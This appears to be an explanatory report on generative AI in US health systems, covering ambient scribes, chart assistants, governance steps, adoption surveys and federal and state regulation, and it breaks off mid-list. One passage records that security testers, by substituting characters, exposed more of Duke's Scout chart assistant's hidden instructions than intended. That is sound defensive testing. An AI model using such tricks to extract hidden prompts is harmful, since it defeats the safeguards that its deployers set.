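# Generative AI in US health systems: governance, validation and the path from pilot to routine use

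## What generative AI does in a health system and how a tool gets from pilot to routine use

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to an instruction. In US medicine it mostly produces text, such as visit notes, replies to patients, summaries of long records and letters to insurers. Health systems, which run one or more hospitals and usually clinics under common management, buy or build these tools. Most of the tools work inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records and in which clinicians do most of their desk work. Epic is the largest US supplier of EHRs. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of nonfederal acute care hospitals had such a tool in their EHR in 2024. Some of these tools have since become part of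 daily work, while others stalled after a trial.

### How a language model differs from a risk score

Nearly all of these tools use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text. The model takes an instruction, called the prompt, and any accompanying material, such as a visit transcript or five years of notes, and computes which word fragments are likely to come next. It adds one fragment, then repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The software often picks among the likely fragments with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

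Hospitals have longer experience with predictive AI, which outputs a score or a class, such as a patient's risk of sepsis or of a fall. Everyone can agree on how to check a sepsis score, which is to wait and count how many high-scoring patients develop sepsis. Predictive models still need monitoring. *From principles to practice*, which compares how hospitals should govern predictive and generative models, lists poorly chosen thresholds, probabilities that drift away from observed rates, and alerts so frequent that staff ignore them. An AI-generated visit summary can't be checked by counting outcomes, because two good doctors would summarise the same admission differently and both summaries could be sound. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) makes much the same distinction. It describes standard accuracy metrics for predictive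 AI but treats the quality of generative output as subjective and dependent on context.

The output of a generative AI tool can also change with the design of the prompt, the amount and order of the information supplied, and updates to the model, according to *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*. Some variation remains even when the prompt is fixed. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 70 prompts were each run repeatedly on fourteen commercial LLM deployments. No deployment returned identical output for every prompt, and twelve of the fourteen changed at least one label. The experiment measured only reproducibility, not whether the labels were correct. A hospital's good test result therefore applies to one prompt and one model version, and a supplier's update may put it out of date.

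### The main uses

An **ambient scribe** records a visit and drafts the clinical note from the recording. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. After the patient consents, the clinician starts recording in the EHR's phone app. When the visit ends, a transcript goes to Microsoft's cloud, and within minutes draft text is ready for the history, examination, results, and assessment and plan sections of the note. The clinician then edits the draft. Stanford's version, described in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, adds a section documenting that the patient knew about the tool and that the clinician reviewed the text.

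Generative AI **drafts replies** to messages that patients send through a hospital's online portal. If a patient asks whether an antibiotic could have caused a new rash, the nurse who opens the message finds a draft that they can send, edit or discard. In live pilots, mostly in Epic's inbox, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

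A **chart assistant** answers questions about one patient's record or summarises it. Two examples that recur in the literature are Stanford's ChatEHR and Duke's Scout. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) includes a testimonial from one pilot user that gives an example of what ChatEHR is for. According to the user, almost 70 stains had failed to classify a lymph node biopsy. ChatEHR then found a diagnosis from outside Stanford buried in the record, and specialists used it to settle the case. Scout attaches a citation to each claim, and clicking the citation opens the source note or result.

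An **automation** is a fixed prompt run on a defined set of records to do one task. One of Stanford's seven automations screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may qualify for inpatient hospice care, saving an estimated 18 to 20 hours of work a day, according to the Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. Automations and chart assistants need very different testing, even when both run on the same model, because a chart assistant's user makes up the task on the spot. For a fixed task like the hospice screen, clinicians can agree on the answers for a sample of patients, called a truth set, and score the output against it.

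**Billing and other administrative text** makes up the rest. *Large Language Models in Surgery* describes Epic's "Penny", which suggests billing codes and drafts appeal letters when an insurer denies a claim. Generative AI could also draft prior authorisation letters, which ask an insurer to approve a drug before it will pay. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write such letters for 29 kidney-medicine scenarios from a single prompt, then graded the correctness and strength of the clinical reasoning.

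### Three kinds of error in one note

Here is an invented case. A 62-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has coughed for three weeks and has twice seen blood in her phlegm. Her chart lists lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, at 10 mg a day. It contains no chest X-ray, and nobody mentions one during the visit. The scribe drafts this:

> 62-year-old woman with three weeks of cough. Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily. Chest X-ray last month was normal.

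The X-ray is a hallucination, since neither the chart nor the conversation supports it. The dose is an inaccuracy because the draft contradicts the chart. The failure to mention blood is an omission. Cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril, so a colleague who read this note later would see a harmless explanation and a reassuring X-ray, and would have no reason to look further.

Shah and colleagues group hallucinations and inaccuracies together as unsupported claims. Their software counts them by splitting a summary into short passages, retrieving the most similar passages from the patient's record, and having a second LLM judge whether the record supports each statement. This method checks only what the summary contains, so it cannot detect omissions such as the missing mention of blood. A published rate of unsupported claims therefore excludes omissions, which in this case were the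 most dangerous of the three kinds of error.

### From proposal to routine use

Health systems name the steps and staff the committees differently, but the usual path is roughly as follows.

| Step | Who acts | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A clinical or operational leader and a technology owner | What the tool is for, who will use it, what could go wrong |
| Security and privacy review | Information security and compliance staff | Whether patient data could leak, or cross from one record to another |
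| Governance approval | The governance committee | Whether to accept the risk, and who answers for the tool |
| Local validation | The project team, with clinicians who know the task | Whether the output is right on the system's own patients and records |
| Pilot | A small group of selected users | Whether the tool fits the work |
| Limited launch | Chosen departments, with trainers and support staff | Whether it holds up among a wider range of users |
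| System-wide access | IT, trainers and department heads | How everyone eligible gets access and training |
| Routine use | Ordinary users, with the tool's owners monitoring | Whether a substantial share keep using it once the extra support ends |

The two owners in the first row, one who knows the clinical workflow and one who knows the software, come from *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke white paper by Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026). Joyce and colleagues want a separate governance team to review the owners' work, if possible with no members in common. They also want the file under review to include local validation results, so at least a first round of validation would come before approval.

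Duke took the steps in yet another order with its own chart assistant, Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout began in September 2025 with a randomised trial and, alongside it, a limited launch to 213 staff who had worked with the developers before. Real use could begin before full approval because everyone joined under a research protocol and gave written consent. The security review ran from January to April 2026. Testers could not pull data across patients, but by substituting characters they exposed more of Scout's hidden instructions than the developers intended. Scout received security approval on 3 April, and the compliance office and the oversight committee for clinical algorithms had given their confirmation by 27 April. On 9 July Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, whose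 holders each had to take a course of about eleven minutes.

Validation continued throughout. In April, clinicians checking a discharge-summary prompt noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only people who knew the conventions of such notes could spot the mistake. The team rewrote the prompt to instruct the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, and later built the same rule into all of Scout.

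Duke also applies a smaller version of this process to each prompt that a user saves for reuse. An author working alone checks every output. Sharing the prompt with up to about five people requires success rates above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patient cases. Sharing it with up to about twenty requires at least 30 evaluated runs. Use across the health system requires governance approval, and two of 752 saved prompts had reached this stage by August 2026. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

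### Bought from the EHR supplier, bought elsewhere, or built

Generative features from the EHR supplier have the shortest path to routine use because the software is already in place. In October 2025, Parkview Health in Indiana switched on 18 of Epic's generative features for all its providers at once, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*. Parkview treated the day as a small EHR launch, with training department by department. But features introduced this way can bypass review, because intake committees review tools that someone proposes, and nobody proposes a feature that arrives in an update to a product already under contract. Health IT leaders quoted in DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) described AI features arriving this way in personnel and finance software, among other products.

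A health system that buys from a separate vendor has to choose a product and write a contract. Cleveland Clinic evaluated several scribes before it chose Ambience Healthcare, then tied contractual milestones to the number of clinicians trained in each of four waves. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the vendor, describe this process in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. Health systems also commonly start smaller. The university system in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* gave a scribe to 31 physicians for two months before offering it more widely. Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to name an internal technology owner even for a tool they buy, and to require the vendor to flag any version change that may affect safety.

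Building in-house gives a health system its own logs and prompts and some control over when the model changes. Stanford reruns an automation's truth set whenever the supplier updates or retires the underlying LLM. Building in-house is also slow. Stanford had a sandbox in April 2023 and launched system-wide in September 2025. "In-house" refers to the software around the model. Duke's Scout runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so Duke also depends on a supplier.

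### Four gaps behind the word "stalled"

Imagine a health system that wants 1,000 clinicians to use an ambient scribe. All the numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | 1,000 | |
| Have access | 800 | No access: 200 |
| Have used it at least once | 480 | Access without use: 320 |
| Still using it six months later | 240 | First use without retention: 240 |
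| Time spent on notes, compared with similar colleagues who lack the tool | No difference | Use without measurable benefit |

An enthusiast could accurately report 60% adoption (480 of the 800 with access) and a sceptic 24% (240 of the 1,000 intended). Real adoption figures also depend on who is counted. At Cleveland Clinic, 4,826 clinicians used the scribe at least once, which is 84% of those who attended training and 79% of those eligible. After a year, clinicians who had used it at least 50 times were using it in 70% of eligible visits, but that figure excludes anyone who gave up early.

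The gaps also have different causes, so more licences would help the 200 but not the 320. At Vanderbilt, about half of the clinicians with access had tried the scribe after two and a half months. Wright and colleagues found that people who never tried it had an Android phone, which the tool did not support, had not heard of it, or lacked the time to set it up. People who tried it and then stopped or cut back complained that editing the draft took longer than their old method, or that the notes were wordy or wrong. A reminder email might get someone in the first group to try the scribe, but it is unlikely to influence anyone in the second.

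The last gap is the hardest to see from inside a health system, because a tool that people use looks like a success. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports an early pilot in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts over five weeks. Their scores on measures of task load and emotional exhaustion improved, but the time they spent reading and writing messages did not change. Whether those results count as a benefit depends on what the health system wanted the tool to achieve.

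Hospital surveys and governance documents mainly provide evidence about access. Usage logs show how many people tried a tool and how many kept using it, but the reasons have to come from users and from the people who ran the launch. Measuring a benefit requires a comparison with clinicians who don't have the tool, which randomised trials provide and comparison studies approximate. Monitoring data and error reports help show whether the text people are using is correct, which no row of the funnel covers.

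## Surveys: how many hospitals use generative AI and how many check it

The American Hospital Association, the main trade body for US hospitals, regularly surveys them about their information technology. Its 2024 survey gives the best national count of hospitals with generative AI in the EHR. The survey is much less useful for estimating how many hospitals check these tools, because the association asked about checks only for predictive AI.

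### What counted as use

The association sent the questionnaire to the chief executive of every US hospital between April and September 2024 and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's IT complete it. Of 4,376 nonfederal general acute care hospitals, 2,253 replied (51.5%). Everson and colleagues analysed the 2,174 that answered the AI questions. They counted a hospital as a user if the respondent said that the hospital or its health system used an LLM integrated into the EHR. The question's examples were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google Gemini and the ambient scribe Nuance DAX. Tools that run outside the EHR did not count, such as ChatGPT in a doctor's browser.

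Almost half the hospitals did not reply, so Everson and colleagues weighted the answers. They estimated how likely a hospital was to respond based on its size, ownership, region, teaching status and a few other traits, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply. For example, if one in four small rural hospitals replied, each reply would count for four hospitals. Of the 2,174 hospitals, 762 (35%) reported use, and weighting lowered this to 31.5%. But weighting cannot correct for differences between otherwise similar hospitals, so if those using AI were more likely to reply, 31.5% is still too high.

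A further 24.7% planned to use generative AI within a year. Another 6.7% planned to use it within five years, 32.0% had no plans and 5.0% did not know. Based on these answers, Everson and colleagues expected more than half of hospitals to be using generative AI by the end of 2025. The forecast depends on hospitals having carried out their plans on time, which nobody has yet checked against a later national survey.

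### Which hospitals had it

| Type of hospital | Using in 2024 | Planning within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic as EHR supplier | 48.8% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Oracle | 15.6% | 22.8% | 61.7% |
| Meditech | 14.3% | 33.9% | 51.7% |
| Major teaching hospital | 53.9% | 25.9% | 20.2% |
| Nonteaching | 25.9% | 20.0% | 54.1% |
| Member of a multihospital system | 38.5% | 29.2% | 32.4% |
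| Independent | 16.3% | 15.0% | 68.8% |
| 400 beds or more | 42.4% | 32.8% | 24.8% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 26.8% | 18.8% | 54.4% |
| Nonprofit | 41.1% | 20.8% | 38.1% |
| For-profit | 6.5% | 51.4% | 42.1% |

These traits overlap, so Everson and colleagues also estimated the effect of each with the others held constant. Epic hospitals were still 21.9 percentage points more likely than Oracle hospitals to be using or planning generative AI, while the gaps by size and by independence shrank to about two points or less, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that small independent hospitals lag mostly because of the EHR they run and their lack of experience with predictive models. But a hospital may run a cheaper EHR because it is small and short of money, in which case the adjustment hides part of its disadvantage. Even after adjustment, hospitals with the highest operating margins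 were 5.2 points more likely to be using or planning generative AI, and those with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were 4.9 points less likely.

System and independent hospitals were already divided in their use of predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal data brief based on the same survey, found that 86% of system hospitals and 37% of independent ones used it. The gap in percentage points is much wider than for generative AI, but the ratio is a little over two to one in both cases.

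A later study, which covered only ambient scribes, found that 62.6% of hospitals running Epic had adopted one by June 2025, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Epic hospitals made up 42.4% of the more than 6,500 hospitals in the sample, so roughly 27% of the whole sample had both Epic and a scribe. A year earlier, only 48.8% of Epic hospitals reported any generative AI. Adoption has probably grown, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the two studies drew on different lists of hospitals.

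### Did the more careful hospitals wait?

The 2024 questionnaire covered three checks that hospitals could run on predictive models with their own data: testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after launch. Everson and colleagues counted a check only if the hospital had applied it to most or all of its predictive models. For the 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models, they compared the number of checks with the use of generative AI.

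| Checks on predictive models | Share of these hospitals | Using generative AI | Planning within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were as likely to be planning generative AI as to be using it, while 61.1% of those that did one check were already using it. Hospitals with no checks were the least likely to have it (first row), so fewer checks did not consistently go with more use. About 80% of hospitals with all three checks were using or planning generative AI, compared with 79% of those with one. The two groups differed in timing, and some of that difference remained after adjustment. Among hospitals that were either using or planning generative AI, those with all three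 checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely than those with one to have started.

Everson and colleagues suggest that some of the planners were able to adopt but wanted stronger evidence first. That may be right, but nobody asked the hospitals why they had not started. Hospital chains could also produce this pattern. For-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, made up more than a quarter of the planners. If a chain checks its predictive models centrally and schedules one launch for all its hospitals the following year, dozens of hospitals will fall into the "all three, planning" cell. The adjustment accounts for ownership and EHR supplier, but the published methods describe no correction for similar answers from hospitals in the same chain.

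The 61.1% also comes from a small group of roughly 170 hospitals. The picture is less dramatic for hospitals that already had generative AI. Calculated from the table, about 47% of them did all three checks on their predictive models and about 23% did none. The hospitals that did none are more worrying, but the survey doesn't show whether hospitals in either group tested their AI scribes. A hospital could check its sepsis model every month and still accept AI-written notes on the supplier's word.

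The share of hospitals that check their models also depends heavily on how many models a hospital must check to be counted. Chang and colleagues report that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored or evaluated at least a few of their models after launch, but only 58% did so for most or all of them. With the same change in threshold, the share checking for bias falls from 74% to 57%, and the share checking accuracy falls from 82% to 71%.

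### Newer hospital surveys

The next questionnaire, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), fills some of these gaps. It lists eight generative uses separately, including ambient documentation, messages to patients and discharge summaries. It also asks what share of a hospital's generative tools have undergone accuracy, bias and post-launch evaluations using local data. The answers would be the first national figures on how many hospitals check generative AI. ASTP, the federal health IT office that funds the survey, has presented 2025 results on data exchange between hospitals in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (2025), but the AI results do not appear to be out yet.

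Those results will need careful reading because the questionnaire's example of accuracy for a generative tool is "usefulness of generated text". A hospital that only asked its doctors whether they liked the drafts could reasonably answer yes to the question about accuracy.

The American Hospital Association's latest questionnaire (2026) adds agentic AI, which can complete tasks such as scheduling on its own. The association also asks whether hospitals use six particular tools routinely or are piloting them. Four are predictive, such as sepsis alerts, and the other two are ambient AI that writes discharge summaries and an AI-driven billing system. The six don't include scribes that write ordinary visit notes, so the survey still won't separate pilots from routine use for one of the most common generative tools.

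Smaller surveys are more recent, but their results vary widely with who answers and how the question is worded. Scottsdale Institute's *Study Reveals Rapid Adoption of Generative AI for Clinical Documentation* describes a survey of 43 health systems with 856 hospitals, an average of about 20 each. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*, all 43 reported "adoption activities" for ambient notes, which could include early preparations. Results from such large systems are weak evidence about adoption at a 25-bed rural hospital.

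According to Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October 2026, up from 18.1% in November 2025. A dental practice and a hospital company each count as one business in this data.

Wording alone can produce a large gap in reported use within one survey. KLAS Research, which surveys health IT customers, found that 79% of organisations used ambient speech technology for clinical documentation but only 22% reported using "generative AI", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. Scribes that draft notes are generative AI, but the survey counted them separately from tools like ChatGPT and Copilot.

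### Physicians: 72%, not 81%

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023. The full results, in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, label the same 81% "any awareness or use". That figure combines the 72% who named at least one AI use in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered.

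The 38% figure for 2023 includes only physicians who named a use, so it can be fairly compared with 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* used the 38% figure. Others, including Garewal (2026) in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, repeated the larger number for 2023.

Even 72% says little about tools that hospitals have installed, because the AMA's list covers 17 uses of any kind of AI. The most common is summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. A doctor can do that with a public chatbot and no approval from anyone. The uses closer to hospital software are less common:

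| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |

Only about a quarter of the respondents worked mainly in a hospital, and the AMA gives no response rate, but the growth is too large to dismiss on those grounds. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a more recent survey, which also found that use surged during 2026 and that many physicians use AI to review medical literature and make clinical decisions.

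### Where "only 18% have governance" comes from

Articles about hospital AI often claim that only 18% of health systems have formal governance for it. In one version, AJMC's *What Health Care Leaders Have Learned From Deploying AI* (2026) reports that 75% of health systems have adopted AI and that 18% "of those organizations" have formal governance. The article cites a blog post from Alignmt.ai, a company that sells AI governance.

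The two percentages come from different surveys, so the 18% is not a share of the 75%. Asser (2026), in *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems*, traces the 75% to a 2026 survey of 120 health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights. The 18% comes from a survey of 233 health system leaders that the same firm ran with the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) in the second quarter of 2025.

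HFMA's *Health system adoption of AI outpaces internal governance and strategy* (2025) describes the 18% as the share of health systems with a "mature AI program", meaning a later-stage governance structure and an evolving or complete AI strategy. A health system with a strict committee but no overall AI strategy would not count, so the 18% does not measure formal governance either. In the same survey, nearly 70% of chief financial officers reported some governance structure, up from 40% in 2024.

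Near two thirds is therefore a more plausible estimate of the share of health systems with governance in 2024 and 2025, and 18% is the wrong figure to use. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a specific committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. That is close to the finance chiefs' answer, although the questions and respondents differed.

Having a committee is weak evidence of oversight, however, and neither survey shows whether any committee has ever rejected or stopped a tool. More than a third of the health systems in HFMA's survey that had invested in AI had no formal data policy for it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

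### How much a "yes" can hide

In the national survey, one person answers for each hospital, and in 2024 that person could answer yes if the "hospital or health system" used an LLM. A small rural hospital could therefore count as a user because doctors at its parent system's main campus had an AI scribe. Independent hospitals have no parent system, so the wording may exaggerate the gap between them and system hospitals. The wording in the 2025 and 2026 questionnaires is "your hospital", which is better but will make any change since 2024 harder to interpret.

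A yes answer also doesn't show how many people at a hospital use the tool. Vanderbilt would have counted as a user even though many clinicians there never tried the scribe. A hospital running a ten-doctor pilot gives the same answer as one that uses a scribe for most visits, and a hospital whose pilot has lapsed may still answer yes if the software is switched on.

Benefit is even harder to establish from a survey, because respondents can report only their impressions. In the survey of 43 large health systems, 53% reported a high level of success with AI for clinical documentation, but the systems rated themselves and there was no comparison group. HFMA's respondents gave cost reduction most often as their reason for investing in AI, but only 39% of the finance chiefs among them expected their investments to reduce costs overall.

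## Laws, regulators and accreditors: what health systems are required or advised to do

Several public bodies each regulate part of the generative AI that a US hospital uses, but no single agency approves it all. Many of their rules apply to software vendors rather than hospitals. The hospital's binding duties concern privacy, discrimination, accurate records and, in some states, telling patients about AI. The hospital is largely free to decide whether to test an AI scribe before using it.

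| Body | What it controls | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including some software | Mainly the maker |
| Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), for a time called ASTP | Federal certification of EHR software | EHR suppliers that want the certificate |
| Office for Civil Rights, in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Privacy and security of patient data; discrimination in health care | Health systems and, for privacy, their vendors |
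| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) | Conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients | Hospitals |
| State legislatures | Varies, but includes consent to recording and telling patients about AI | Providers in that state |
| Joint Commission | Accreditation, and a voluntary AI certification | Organisations that apply |

### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, and a plain-language guide from CITI Program, a training provider, both explain the test. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

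- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not make the decision.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

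The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version. It issued the guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a revised text on 29 January, according to *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (Chen, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover software for patients or caregivers, so a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis directly to a patient can't rely on it, even if the same model would be exempt when a doctor uses it.

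The DocNotes blog post *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites some of the guidance's many examples. Drug interaction checks, long-term risk calculators and lists of possible diagnoses can be exempt, but software that detects sepsis or a stroke from real-time data cannot.

The biggest change in 2026 concerns software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now exercise "enforcement discretion" for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption because the agency still regards the software as a device. It is choosing not to enforce the device rules, and it could reverse that choice without Congress.

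Most ambient scribes fall outside device regulation because their makers sell them for documentation and don't claim that they diagnose or treat anyone. The Cures Act also excludes administrative software and, under certain conditions, electronic patient records, as long as the maker does not intend the software to interpret the record for diagnosis or treatment. The guidance text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* acknowledges that many people use "clinical decision support" broadly enough to include documentation templates and patient summaries, but that label does not make a template a device. Device status depends on the intended use, which the maker is the first to describe. A scribe can therefore be used in thousands of exam rooms without the FDA having reviewed its error rate.

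### The federal AI label that ends on 28 December 2026

ONC certifies EHR software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing data. Since January 2025, a supplier whose certified software included a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, and how it would be maintained. The definition of "predictive" included models that learn from training data and output a recommendation or analysis, so a language model that advised on a diagnosis could fall under it.

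Suppliers also had to manage the risks of these tools and publish a summary of how they did so. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), certified software had to let users give feedback on a tool's output and export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. A hospital could have used these exports to find departments where doctors kept rejecting a tool's advice.

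On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule, which removes both the source attributes and the suppliers' duty to manage risk. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026), a date Nonalgorithmic gives as 28 December. The old duties formally stand until then.

ONC originally proposed to eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It eventually removed 14, revised seven and kept 39, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC therefore dropped much of its plan but still removed the AI label. The expected $1.55 billion in savings comes from the whole rule. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) describes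 the rule's broader aim as making certification easier for developers.

ONC gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and review their safety.

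Low use at the bedside is weak evidence against the document, because a committee reads it once, before approving a purchase. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in the contract. Nonalgorithmic advises asking for it again at every model update.

The label applied only to tools that the EHR supplier provided as part of certified software, so a scribe from a separate vendor or a chart assistant that a hospital built itself could fall outside it. The label also contained the developer's own account of the tool, from which a hospital could not determine how the tool would perform on its patients.

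### Privacy and discrimination

The Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health data. A vendor that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a contract limiting what it may do with the data, and the hospital must analyse the security risks. HIPAA does not require a hospital to ask patients before it uses their data for treatment or ordinary operations, so any duty to get consent for an AI scribe must come from state law or the hospital's own policy.

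HHS finalised a new privacy rule in November 2026 that sets a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. Those records include any notes that an AI scribe drafted.

The non-discrimination rule issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools for supporting care decisions use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. Identifying those inputs is fairly simple for a risk score with twelve listed inputs. But a chart assistant reads free text, and almost every note includes the patient's age and sex, so a hospital should probably assume that the duty applies. The rule doesn't set a particular test for "reasonable efforts".

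The same rule requires a qualified human translator to review a hospital's machine translations when accuracy is essential. Discharge instructions that an LLM has translated into Spanish would be an obvious example.

### State laws on telling patients

California's Assembly Bill 3030 took effect in January 2025. A provider that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. This doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews the message first, so a nurse can check an AI-drafted portal reply and send it without mentioning AI. The law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

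Texas has two relevant laws. Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it. House Bill 149, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used "in relation to" a health care service or treatment. That wording could include AI scribes, although they do not interact with patients as chatbots do.

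Illinois passed a narrower law in August 2025. It requires therapists who use AI support in a recorded or transcribed session to tell the client in writing what the AI is for and to obtain consent. A health system with clinics in all three states might need three different procedures for the same AI scribe.

### One patient, two tools

The invented 62-year-old woman from earlier visits a hospital clinic with a three-week cough and blood in her phlegm. The clinic records the visit with an ambient scribe, and her doctor then asks a chart assistant what could be causing the cough.

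Before recording a visit, the clinic needs a privacy contract with the AI scribe's vendor and a security risk analysis. In California it also needs the patient's consent to record a confidential conversation, and patients have sued health systems over recorded visits. The scribe's draft note then includes an invented X-ray and the wrong dose of lisinopril, and it doesn't mention blood. CMS requires hospitals to keep accurate records and the person responsible for an entry to authenticate it, so the doctor who signs the draft becomes responsible for its errors.

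The hospital decides nearly everything else. No federal rule sets an acceptable error rate for scribes or requires the clinic to test one on its own visits. However, a single new feature could change the scribe's regulatory status. If the vendor added software that analysed the sound of the cough for signs of pneumonia, that software would probably be processing a medical signal, and the FDA could treat it as a device.

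The chart assistant starts out closer to the line between exempt software and a regulated device. Suppose it lists lung cancer, tuberculosis and a side effect of lisinopril as possible diagnoses, with links to the relevant notes. Such a list can be exempt if it is for a doctor, but only if the doctor can review the basis for it. The links show where the facts came from but not why the model put one diagnosis above another, and it is unclear how much explanation would satisfy the FDA.

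If the assistant answers only "lisinopril side effect", its maker would find it hard to claim enforcement discretion, because coughing blood has several possible causes and a single answer is not clinically appropriate. But the assistant might give one cause or several depending on how the doctor phrases the question. The FDA's test depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so it suits software with a fixed task much better than a tool whose users choose the task.

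The non-discrimination rule also applies to the assistant, as does the duty in Texas to tell the patient about its use. If the assistant came with the EHR, the hospital could consult the supplier's model card until 28 December. The hospital would still have to decide which questions doctors may ask, how to test the answers and who should watch for mistakes.

### The seven elements of the voluntary guidance

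The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit membership group, offer advice on those decisions. When the Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership in June 2025, it aimed to reach more than 80% of US health care organisations. The partners published *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* that September, after the Joint Commission had convened more than 20 groups, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. It has seven elements:

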